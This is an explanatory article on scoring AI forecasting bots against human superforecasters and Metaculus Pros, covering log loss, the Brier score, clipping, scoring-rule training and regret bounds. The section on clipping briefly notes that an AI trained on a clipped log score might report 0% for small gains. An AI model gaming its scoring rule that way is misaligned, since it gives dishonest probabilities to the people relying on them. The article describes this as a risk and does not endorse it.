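# Using cumulative log-loss regret to compare AI forecasters with human superforecasters

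## Forecasting questions, superforecasters and AI forecasters

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events that statistical models handle badly because the data are thin or the situation is new. Researchers study it through tournaments, in which many forecasters give probabilities on the same questions and the organisers grade them once the answers are known. Language models now compete in these tournaments. In the latest result, Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a team of ten professional forecasters ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Cumulative log-loss regret is one way to measure which side forecast better, and by how much. It adds up, over a set of questions, how much worse or better the AI's probabilities were than a chosen rival's, given what happened.

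### What counts as a forecasting question

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event, but most questions people ask about the future are too vague to score. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as a bad example, since two readers could disagree about whether it had happened. It suggests asking instead what score the country will receive in a named annual report on political freedom.

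Each question has three dates. Forecasting starts on the open date, nobody can submit or revise a forecast after the closing date, and the organisers expect to know the answer on the resolution date. On Metaculus, the closing and resolution dates must be at least an hour apart. Only the platform's administrators can resolve a question, which means declaring its answer. They follow the resolution criteria, a written statement of what counts as Yes, which source decides, and what happens in unusual cases. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, and any background material posted alongside them normally doesn't affect the resolution.

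The three common question formats differ in what the forecaster submits. The examples below come from the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for AI systems. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the outcomes.

| Format | Question | What the forecaster submits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026? | One probability, for Yes | Yes |
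| Numeric | Average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 | A probability distribution over prices | $4.103 a gallon |
| Multiple choice | Where March 2026 ranks among the warmest Marches, according to the US weather agency NOAA: first, 2nd–3rd, 4th–10th or lower | A probability for each option, adding up to 100% | 2nd–3rd |

Metaculus does not score questions that it annuls or resolves as Ambiguous. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, for instance because news reports conflict, and annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question failed to cover them. One question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, but the question's author had not known. The administrators resolved it as Ambiguous (annulment did not exist until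 April 2023). In spring 2026, Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 tournament questions, which left 297 to score.

### The Good Judgment Project and its superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from an open forecasting competition that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set it up, and five academic teams competed on the kinds of geopolitical and economic questions that those agencies put to their analysts. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that it drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had reported in 2005 that 284 subject experts, who made about 29,000 predictions, struggled to outperform even simple statistical models. He and Barbara Mellers led one of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project.

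*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of IARPA's forecasting tournament. IARPA chose more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea, and ranked the teams by cumulative Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. The Good Judgment Project won. Its best method of combining forecasts did 60% better than the simple average of a control group of untrained people working alone, and 40% better than the other teams.

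Each year the project also placed the top 2% of its forecasters in elite teams of twelve. Several experts whom the project consulted expected these forecasters to fall back towards the average, since among thousands of participants some will have an excellent year by luck. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the main paper on the group, reports that their high accuracy persisted two years in a row. In the second year the averaged forecasts of five such teams beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Some turnover is to be expected with any sharp cut-off, even where the underlying skill is stable.

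It is harder to say how much of the performance came from talent, because the project also gave the people it selected able colleagues and told them they were exceptional. Tetlock and colleagues left open how well the superforecasters would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with a flattering one. They attributed roughly ten percent of the project's advantage each to better recruitment, training in avoiding biases, and collaborative work, and a further 35% to the statistical method of combining forecasts. The accuracy that made superforecasters famous is largely that of combined forecasts, so a superforecaster working alone is probably a weaker opponent for an AI.

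"Superforecaster" is also a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which the company published in July 2026, Warren Hatch writes that a candidate needs at least 100 questions on its public site, Good Judgment Open, before it will consider certification. He describes superforecasting as a team-based process and objects to calling anyone who happens to forecast well a superforecaster.

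### Pros, crowds and market prices

Hatch wrote mainly to dispute claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters, but he also pointed out that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters. Metaculus hires the Pros for their record on its platform and their habit of explaining their reasoning clearly. They also work for outside clients, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In its public reply, Metaculus stated that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions and the median Pro over 900, and estimated that all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform's users. The Pros are therefore unlikely to have been selected by luck, but these figures don't show whether they are more accurate than certified superforecasters. Neither side cited a contest in which both groups answered the same questions.

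The human forecasters also work under different conditions. In the FutureEval tournaments, ten Pros see one another's forecasts and can discuss each question in comments, much as the Good Judgment Project's teams did. ForecastBench, the other major comparison of AI with humans, uses superforecasters' 2024 forecasts as its human baseline. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about teamwork agrees with the Good Judgment Project's own experiments. In this respect, the Pros worked more like the original superforecasters than ForecastBench's superforecasters did.

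ForecastBench also has a much weaker human baseline, the median forecast of "the general public". In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) use that term for survey respondents with little or no forecasting experience. In 2024 the leading language models were about as accurate as that median and clearly less accurate than the superforecasters. The gap with superforecasters has since closed or nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

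The community prediction on Metaculus is much harder to beat than a public survey. It is the median of users' current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is roughly 60%, and it barely changes if the third person moves from 20% to 1%. Users volunteer to forecast and receive scores for it, and their individual errors partly cancel. Metaculus reports that in every two-year period since 2016, the community prediction would have ranked in the top ten of the site's global leaderboard if it were one person. A bot that beats the average Metaculus user may therefore still lose badly to the community prediction.

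A prediction market produces a crowd probability through trading. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event is 40% likely has reason to buy at 30 cents and to sell at 50. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so a price of 30 cents is a rough estimate of 30%. In a market with few traders, the price may stay stale for days. Karger and colleagues favoured actively traded markets when they picked questions, reasoning that these tend to be better questions. In the IARPA contest, Tetlock and colleagues found that markets and collaborative teams improved accuracy about equally. An AI system with a search tool can look up the market price, which is already a good forecast.

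Writers have often confused these groups. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared twelve models with forecasters whom Metaculus had paid because they had done well in its earlier tournaments. She first called them superforecasters, then changed this to "expert forecasters" when she learned that the term was a trademark. A footnote explains the change, but the old term still appears elsewhere in her text. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), calls the Metaculus Pros "top professional superforecasters". *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally gave superforecasters credit that belonged to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method", an algorithm for combining many people's forecasts, and now carries a correction. An AI's regret against the general public,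 its regret against ten Pros and its regret against a market price are separate quantities, and a headline that it has "matched superforecasters" could be based on any of them.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster, or bot, is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that feeds it information and collects its answers. The simplest well-documented examples are the Metac Bots, which Metaculus runs. In spring 2026 there were 65. Nearly all used the same procedure and prompt but different models, so that differences in score would mostly reflect the model.

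First the program fetches a question with its background, resolution criteria and fine print. It then queries a search service, most often AskNews, and receives summaries of recent news. In Lu's similar set-up, the service returned 30 articles per question, dating back up to 60 days before the question opened, and another language model had already shortened each one to a few sentences. In this design, the forecasting model sees the question, the news summaries and today's date, and never browses the web.

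All this goes into a prompt of about 30 lines, in which the model plays a professional forecaster at a job interview. Before giving its forecast as a percentage, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

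The program then repeats the forecast, because the same model gives somewhat different answers to the same prompt each time. Metac Bots forecast five times and combine the results. If the five runs give 12%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 60%, the mean is about 25%, but the median is 18% because one outlier has little effect on it. Finally, the program submits the combined forecast through the platform's API before the question closes, without human review.

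Competitors build more elaborate versions. The winner of the spring 2025 tournament, whose maker Metaculus interviewed, wrote two research reports for each question, one on the outside view (how often similar things have happened) and one on the inside view (the particulars of the case). Its search ran through six or seven steps, with the model choosing what to look up next, and its final five forecasts came from three different models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winning bots also adjust their forecasts afterwards. They correct for known overconfidence or underconfidence, and keep their probabilities between a minimum and a maximum to limit the loss from any single wrong forecast.

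Metaculus estimates that good engineering of this sort improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, provided that the bot already uses a strong model. The advantage seems to have grown, since the best Metac Bot came second of 96 entrants in spring 2025 but 18th of 173 a year later. A result for "AI" can therefore describe a bare model with a stock prompt, one tuned bot, or the median of ten such bots, and these differ in accuracy much as a single forecaster differs from a team.

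AI forecasting is fast and cheap by human standards. Alexander asked a commercial system from FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and answered 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but forecasters who share the same public information could share the same mistake, and nobody can check the answer before 2040.

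### Grading a probability

A single probability is hard to call right or wrong even after the question resolves, since an event with a 7% chance should happen seven times in a hundred. Counting correct calls does not help much either, because, as Alexander observes, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise shows no skill. Organisers instead use a scoring rule, a formula that turns each probability and its outcome into a number, and add or average these numbers over many questions. The two usual choices are log loss and the Brier score, and under both a forecaster expects the best result by reporting an honest probability. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* includes some single questions on which the bots and the Pros disagreed sharply. The Pros put 6% on Chinese youth unemployment exceeding 18.0% in August 2024, the bots put 62% on it, and it happened. The Pros put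 78% on Elon Musk attending the 2025 Super Bowl, the bots put 20% on it, and he did not attend. The bots score better on both questions under any sensible rule. But Metaculus picked these cases because the gaps were so large, and a single miss at 6% could come from either a bad forecast or a good forecast of an unlikely event that happened.

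## Log loss and how it differs from the Brier score

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. It is 0 for a forecaster who gave that outcome 100% and 0.69 for one who gave it 50%, and it has no upper limit. On the Chinese youth unemployment question, which resolved Yes, the Pros gave Yes 6%, for a loss of 2.81, and the bots gave it 62%, for a loss of 0.48. On the Super Bowl question, which resolved No, the Pros gave No 22% and the bots gave it 80%, so their losses were 1.51 and 0.22. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The Pros scored 0.88 and the bots 0.14 on the first question, and 0.61 and 0.04 on the second.

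Over a longer list of questions, log loss and the Brier score can rank different forecasters first because they convert probabilities into penalties differently.

### Three kinds of question, several conventions

If a forecaster gives Yes a probability of p on a binary question, the log loss is −ln p if the answer is Yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is No. For a multiple-choice question, it is −ln of the probability given to the option that happened. Metaculus calls the same quantity without the minus sign the log score, so higher is better and scores on these questions are never above zero. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this proved unintuitive, which is one reason the site also shows scores that are based on the log score but can be positive.

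On a numeric question the forecaster submits a probability density curve, and log loss is minus the logarithm of the density at the true value. A density can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative. Suppose two people forecast the April 2026 petrol price, which turned out to be $4.103. One spreads the probability evenly from $3.90 to $4.30, a density of 2.5 per dollar, and the other from $3 to $5, a density of 0.5 per dollar. Their losses are −0.92 and 0.69. With prices in cents, the losses become 3.69 and 5.30. Each loss means little alone because it depends on the unit, but the difference between the two is 1.61 in either unit.

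Forecasters can also exploit the scoring of densities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a standard reference on the theory, describes a machine-learning challenge from that year in which the true values could only fall on certain points, so entrants had an incentive to put tall, thin spikes there. Metaculus limits how sharp a curve can be, which also limits the best possible score.

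The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would stop forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. In his worked example, ten forecasts of rain score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

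Brier added up the squared errors for every option, including both rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2. The usual binary version counts only the error on the Yes probability and is exactly half as large, as *RCProb* (2026), a paper on classification algorithms, points out. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the AI forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, instead divides the sum by the number of options. Readers need to know which version a paper uses to interpret its scores. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that training cut a model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Their questions often have several options, and spreading the probability evenly over them scores 0.771, so the model beat that baseline both before and after training. Both scores would be very poor on the binary scale, where a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25.

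### Why honest forecasts do best

The logarithmic rule goes back to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952), a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society that proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and linked it to information theory. The encouragement works as follows. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected log loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

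The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected loss has a single minimum, at p = q. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected loss only by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

At the minimum, the expected loss is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), the entropy of the event. No forecaster can get below it in the long run, however well informed, because the event itself is uncertain. The excess over the entropy is

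q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability to the forecast. It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other.

The expected Brier score, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², splits in the same way into q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is again unavoidable, and the second is the squared difference between the forecast p and the true probability q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this result when it adopts the Brier score.

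Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses a die to show why grading forecasts is hard. The correct probability that a fair die will show a six is one in six, yet on any single roll that forecast scores worse than a lucky guess of 0% or 100%. On average, though, the correct forecast scores best. Here are the expected scores for the correct forecast and two wrong ones.

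| Forecast for a six | Expected log loss | Excess | Expected Brier score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.542 | 0.091 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| One in six | 0.451 | 0 | 0.139 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.498 | 0.047 | 0.157 | 0.018 |

The correct forecast scores best under both rules, but the rules rank the two wrong forecasts differently. Under log loss, 5% falls short of the correct forecast by about twice as much as 30% does. Under the Brier score, 30% is slightly worse. More rolls of the die would not change this, since these are already long-run averages. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, make the general point that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so the choice of rule has to suit the purpose. All real forecasters are imperfect, so this applies to every comparison of AI systems with humans.

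Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on a theorem by Schervish, describe a proper scoring rule as a weighted total of the losses a forecast causes for people who act at different probability thresholds. One person might cancel an outdoor event if the chance of rain is above 50%, while another might evacuate a town if the chance of a flood is above 1%. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, whereas log loss gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so the 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as the 50% one.

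Splitting log loss into an unavoidable part, the entropy, and an excess also helps when comparing two forecasters. If both answer the same questions, their entropy is the same and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) compares its models by a simple difference in log loss for this reason. Regret is the same difference, taken between an AI and its comparator.

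### Only the probability of the actual outcome counts

Log loss depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, a property statisticians call locality. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other options. For example, two forecasters predicted where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches, and both gave 60% to the correct answer, "2nd–3rd". The first put the remaining 40% on "4th–10th", while the second put 20% on "first" and 10% on each of the other two options. Both have a log loss of 0.51, but their Brier scores, summed over the options, are 0.32 and 0.22, because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total.

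With three or more options, the logarithm is essentially the only local rule that is also proper. Suppose a rule imposes a penalty s(x) when an option given probability x happens. For honest reporting to minimise the expected penalty, x times the slope of s at x must be the same for every option. Since the probabilities can be almost any numbers that add up to 1, this product must be constant, which makes s logarithmic. With two options, the condition only links x to 1 − x, and the Brier score satisfies it too, so locality gives no reason to prefer either rule on binary questions.

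McCutcheon (2019) notes in *In favor of logarithmic scoring* that Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this uniqueness result half a century earlier, and shows that it holds even without their assumption that the rule is differentiable. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts*, a paper on weather forecasts, likewise finds that there is effectively only one proper, local score. It is less clear whether locality is desirable. Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider this open to debate, and some atmospheric scientists want forecasts to get credit for near misses.

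For numeric questions, the continuous ranked probability score gives credit for putting probability near the outcome. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether petrol will cost more than $4.00 or more than $4.01. If the price turns out to be $4.103, a narrow curve centred on $4.15 scores better than one centred on $4.60, even if both have almost no density at that price. Under log loss, the two could score about the same.

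### Unlimited losses and the floor

The worst possible Brier score on a binary question is 1. Log loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite loss. Even a finite loss can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that ten events all happen. Forecaster A gave nine of them 99% and the tenth 1%, while forecaster B gave each of them 65%. A has the better total Brier score (0.98 against 1.23), but B has the better total log loss (4.31 against 4.70, using natural logarithms).

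B has the lower total log loss, 4.31 against A's 4.70, but A has the lower total Brier score, 0.98 against B's 1.23. A's miss on the tenth event accounts for 4.61 of its log loss, and A would have won under log loss too if it had given that event 1.5% instead of 1%. Under the Brier score, A would have won whatever probability it gave that event, because even a forecast of 0% would have added only 1 to its total.

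Summed log loss has a direct interpretation that summed squared error lacks. If the events are independent, the product of the probabilities a forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence, and summed log loss is minus the logarithm of that product. A was nearly perfect on nine of the ten events but gave the whole sequence a probability of about 0.9%. B gave it about 1.3%, roughly 1.5 times as much, so B has the lower log loss.

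Researchers often avoid infinite losses by clipping, or replacing any probability below a floor with the floor itself. With a floor of 0.001, the largest possible loss on a question is 6.91. This floor does not change the ranking of A and B, because A's lowest forecast was 0.01. A floor of 0.02 would cut A's total to about 4.0 and put A ahead. The 0.001 floor can also change a ranking. If A had given the tenth event 0.0001 and B had given each event 45%, the unclipped totals would be 9.30 for A and 7.99 for B, but clipping at 0.001 would lower A's total to 7.00 and put A ahead. The choice of floor can therefore determine which forecaster ranks higher, and two studies that both report log loss may have used different clipping rules.

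Clipping also weakens the incentive to be honest. Ye and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is no longer proper once a floor applies to the probability of the actual outcome. With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance has an expected loss of 0.0079 if they report 0.1%, but only 0.0069 if they report 0%, because the floor caps the penalty if the event happens and there is no loss if it doesn't. Reporting 0% gives a lower expected loss than honesty for any belief below about 0.27%. Clipping at both ends, so that 100% also becomes 99.9%, removes this advantage, but then every forecast below 0.1% gets the same score. A human is unlikely to pursue such tiny gains per question, but an AI system that trains on the score might.

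### One model trained under five scoring rules

Language models can learn to forecast from questions that have already resolved, with a scoring rule as the reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper scoring rule matters. They trained a separate copy of the language model GPT-OSS-120B under each of five rules: log, Brier, spherical, and two "beta" rules, which weight the decision thresholds unevenly. Beta(2,8) puts most of the weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it around 50%.

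The 8,041 binary questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The team used 7,076 for training and kept 965 for testing, of which 28.5% resolved Yes. For each training question, the model saw only news from before a cutoff date and wrote eight answers. The algorithm then made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and those below it less likely. Each copy of the model trained for 200 steps with identical settings. The team clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

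For the test, each copy answered every question five times. In the table, calibration error is the average gap, over ten bands of probability, between the probabilities a model stated and how often the events happened. Lower is better in every column.

| Training rule | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
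| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |

With one training run per condition, Brier training gave the best Brier score, and log training gave the best log loss and calibration. However, the two Brier scores differ by only 0.0005, whereas either kind of training improved on the original model by about 0.02. When the team repeated the log and Brier conditions with three runs each, log training had the better average on all three measures, including the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), but the Brier-trained runs differed from one another by more than the gap between those averages. The advantage in log loss looks firmer, because all three log-trained runs beat all three Brier-trained ones.

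The method of combining answers also matters. When the team took the median of the five answers in the original experiment, the Brier-trained model scored best on both log loss and Brier score. Turtel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates forecasting errors into bias, noise and lack of information. The log-trained model had less noise, while the Brier-trained model made better use of information, a difference that persisted across the repeated runs. A median removes some noise, so it would help the noisier Brier-trained model more. The Brier-trained model also wrote answers more than twice as long, so some of its advantage may come from extra reasoning rather than the scoring rule.

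Ye and colleagues also studied a common version of the training algorithm that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. They prove that this step can shift the probability that the model has an incentive to report, even when the underlying rule is strictly proper. Both teams left the step out. For benchmarks, these experiments support only a modest conclusion. A model trained under one proper rule can do well under another, as in the log and Brier conditions, but not every rule works equally well for training. Beta(8,8) training lowered the original model's log loss by only 0.005, while the other four rules lowered it by 0.031 to 0.045.

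### Which rule a benchmark should use

Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast unlikely events that would matter a great deal. The Brier score barely penalizes errors on such events. If events of some kind happen 1% of the time and a forecaster always gives them 0.001%, the forecast is too low by a factor of a thousand, but the error adds only 0.0001 per question to the expected Brier score. Saying 40% when the true probability is 50% adds a hundred times as much. Under log loss, the first error is the larger one, adding about 0.059 per question compared with about 0.020 for the second. An AI's Brier score is therefore a poor measure of whether it can tell a remote risk from a negligible one.

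One argument for the Brier score is that it limits how much a single question can worsen a forecaster's result. This matters when questions are ambiguous or the organisers make mistakes, since a forecaster who rightly said 0.1% would incur a log loss of 6.91 nats if the question were wrongly resolved as Yes. *RCProb* reports the Brier score alongside log loss because the Brier score has an upper limit and needs no clipping, so forecasts of 0% and 100% can be scored without choosing a floor.

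Most AI forecasting studies use the Brier score. Levy describes it as the most common way of evaluating such forecasts, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* chose it as one of the most popular proper scoring rules, and Ye and colleagues use it for their main results. Habit probably explains much of this preference. IARPA ranked its teams by Brier score, and Good Judgment Open still uses it, according to Waghmare and Ziegel, so most published results on human forecasting are Brier scores. McCutcheon notes that the log rule is used less in applied fields than its mathematical properties would suggest. Anyone with the individual forecasts and outcomes can calculate both scores, but if a benchmark publishes only one average, readers can't check whether the other score would change the ranking.

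## Regret: the loss minus that of an oracle, an expert or a human team

An AI's regret is its total log loss on a set of questions minus the total log loss of a comparator on the same questions, so positive regret means that the AI did worse. If the AI gave probability a to the outcome that happened, and the comparator gave it probability c, the question adds

−ln a − (−ln c) = ln(c/a)

nats to the regret. Cumulative regret is the running sum of these terms.

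Suppose that a human team and an AI forecast the same five binary questions.

| Question | Human: Yes | AI: Yes | Outcome | Human's loss | AI's loss | Regret | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | Yes | 0.223 | 0.357 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | No | 0.357 | 0.223 | −0.134 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | No | 0.105 | 0.051 | −0.054 | −0.054 |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | No | 0.916 | 1.204 | 0.288 | 0.234 |
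| 5 | 90% | 97% | Yes | 0.105 | 0.030 | −0.075 | 0.159 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | | 1.707 | 1.866 | 0.159 | |

The AI did better on three of the five questions, but it ended with a regret of 0.159 nats because it lost more on questions 1 and 4 than it gained on the others. If question 4 had resolved Yes, the same forecasts would have given a regret of −0.283.

The AI's total of 1.866 means little alone, since the same forecaster would score very differently on five easy questions and five hard ones. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020) explain in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* that without assumptions about how the outcomes arise, nobody can limit the total loss in advance, so researchers study the difference between it and a reference forecaster's loss. Hard questions raise both losses, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the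 effect of difficulty. The remaining difference depends on which reference forecaster is chosen.

### An oracle

An oracle knows the true probability of each event but not its outcome. If the true probability is q and the AI forecasts p, the AI's expected regret on the question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is the avoidable part of its expected log loss. Expected regret over a set of questions is the sum of these divergences, and it can't be negative because no divergence is negative.

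If the human forecasts in the table were the true probabilities, the AI's expected regret would be about 0.15 nats, with question 5 contributing 0.053. The AI was only seven percentage points off on that question, compared with ten on questions 1, 2 and 4, but log loss penalizes errors of the same size more heavily near 0% and 100%.

An AI can still beat the oracle by luck, as it did on questions 2, 3 and 5 in the example, but large wins are rare. If the AI gives an event probability p and the oracle gives it q, the ratio of the AI's probability for the actual outcome to the oracle's is p/q with probability q and (1 − p)/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is 1. The same holds for the product of the ratios over many questions. A positive quantity with an expected value of 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. A lead of three nats corresponds to a product of about 20,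 so the AI has at most a 5% chance of finishing that far ahead of the oracle.

Nobody can calculate regret against an oracle for real events, because each event happens once and shows only its outcome, not its true probability. In a simulation, researchers can calculate it because they set the true probability. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated 100 traders betting repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 50%. Each trader had a fixed belief, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. An oracle forecasting 50% every time would have had a total loss of 10.40 nats. A trader who always forecast two-thirds would have had a loss of 9.55, beating the oracle by 0.85 nats through luck. The next comparator, whoever turns out to have done best, has usually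 had some luck too.

The "true probability" of a one-off event also depends on what the oracle knows. An oracle who had read a company's internal plans would give a more confident forecast of its next product launch than one who had read only the newspapers. If the oracle knew the outcome, its loss would be zero and the AI's regret would equal the AI's log loss.

### The best of several experts

Much of the theory of regret concerns a group of N experts. Regret is then the AI's total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss after all the questions have resolved. *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler et al., 1998) defines it as the extra loss from not having followed the best expert's advice throughout. The AI is compared with the same expert on every question, rather than with whoever did best on each one.

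A forecaster who can see all the experts' probabilities can guarantee a total log loss close to the best expert's without knowing in advance who that will be. The forecaster does this with a Bayesian mixture, which gives each of the N experts a starting weight of 1/N and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. When a question resolves, the mixture multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 for the next forecast.

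To see why this works, leave out the rescaling, which does not affect the forecasts as long as one divides by the sum of the weights. After n questions, an expert's weight is P/N, where P is the product of the probabilities that this expert gave to the actual outcomes. On each question, the mixture's probability for the actual outcome equals the sum of the weights after the question divided by the sum before it. Multiplying these fractions together cancels every sum except the first, which is 1, and the last. The probability that the mixture gave to the whole sequence of outcomes is therefore

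(P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/N,

which is at least P_best/N. Taking minus the logarithm gives

mixture's total loss ≤ best expert's total loss + ln N.

The bound does not depend on the number of questions. With ten experts, regret is at most 2.3 nats, whatever the outcomes. If the two experts were the human team and the AI from the example, the mixture would have a total loss of 1.783, which is 0.076 more than the human team's. The bound for two experts is ln 2, or 0.693.

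Suppose that nine of ten experts give every event 10%, the tenth gives every event 90%, and all the events happen. A simple average of the ten forecasts is 18% each time, which adds 1.61 nats of regret per question, or 161 nats after 100 questions. The mixture also starts at 18%, but it rises to 50% on the second question and 82% on the third. Its total regret is 2.29 nats after three questions and never exceeds 2.31.

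*Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (Wu, Heidari and colleagues, 2022) credits the ln N result to the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk, who obtained it from a more general method he called the aggregating algorithm. The result also appears in the standard textbook on the subject, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Vovk writes in *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* that DeSantis and colleagues had already analysed the Bayesian mixture for log loss, which is a special case of his algorithm.

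The Bayesian mixture behind this guarantee can never beat the best expert, because its probability for the whole sequence is an average of the experts' probabilities, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Taking a simple average of the forecasts on each question can do better. For example, if one expert gives the actual outcomes of two questions 90% and 30%, and another gives them 30% and 90%, each gives the pair a probability of 0.27. Their simple average is 60% both times, which gives 0.36. The mixture's forecasts are 60% and then 45%, because its weight shifts towards the expert who did well first, and their product is exactly 0.27. People combine forecasts mainly because errors partly cancel, and a method that shifts weight towards the best expert gives up some of that benefit in return for protection against the worst case.

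A comparator that can switch experts during the sequence, using one for the first hundred questions and another for the rest, can be harder to beat than the best single expert. Koolen and van Erven's *Freezing and Sleeping* (2010) studies comparators of this type. It shows that, for an existing method, the extra loss is at most ln N for each expert chosen, plus a term for describing which questions belong to which expert. With three choices among ten experts, the first term is at most 6.9 nats. The method therefore helps only when the experts' relative performance changes a good deal between parts of the sequence.

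An AI in a forecasting tournament usually cannot use the mixture. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Each question also closes before the next one opens, but its answer often comes much later, so a bot would have to submit many forecasts before learning which expert deserved more weight. Without that feedback, the mixture keeps its equal weights and becomes a simple average, which has no guarantee. The ln N limit therefore applies to a combiner that can see the experts' forecasts, and a bot's regret against the best Pro has no upper limit. Part of that regret also arises because the best Pro is chosen after the results are known. If ten Pros were equally skilled, one would still finish first, and an equally skilled AI would on average have positive regret against that person.

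### A human team

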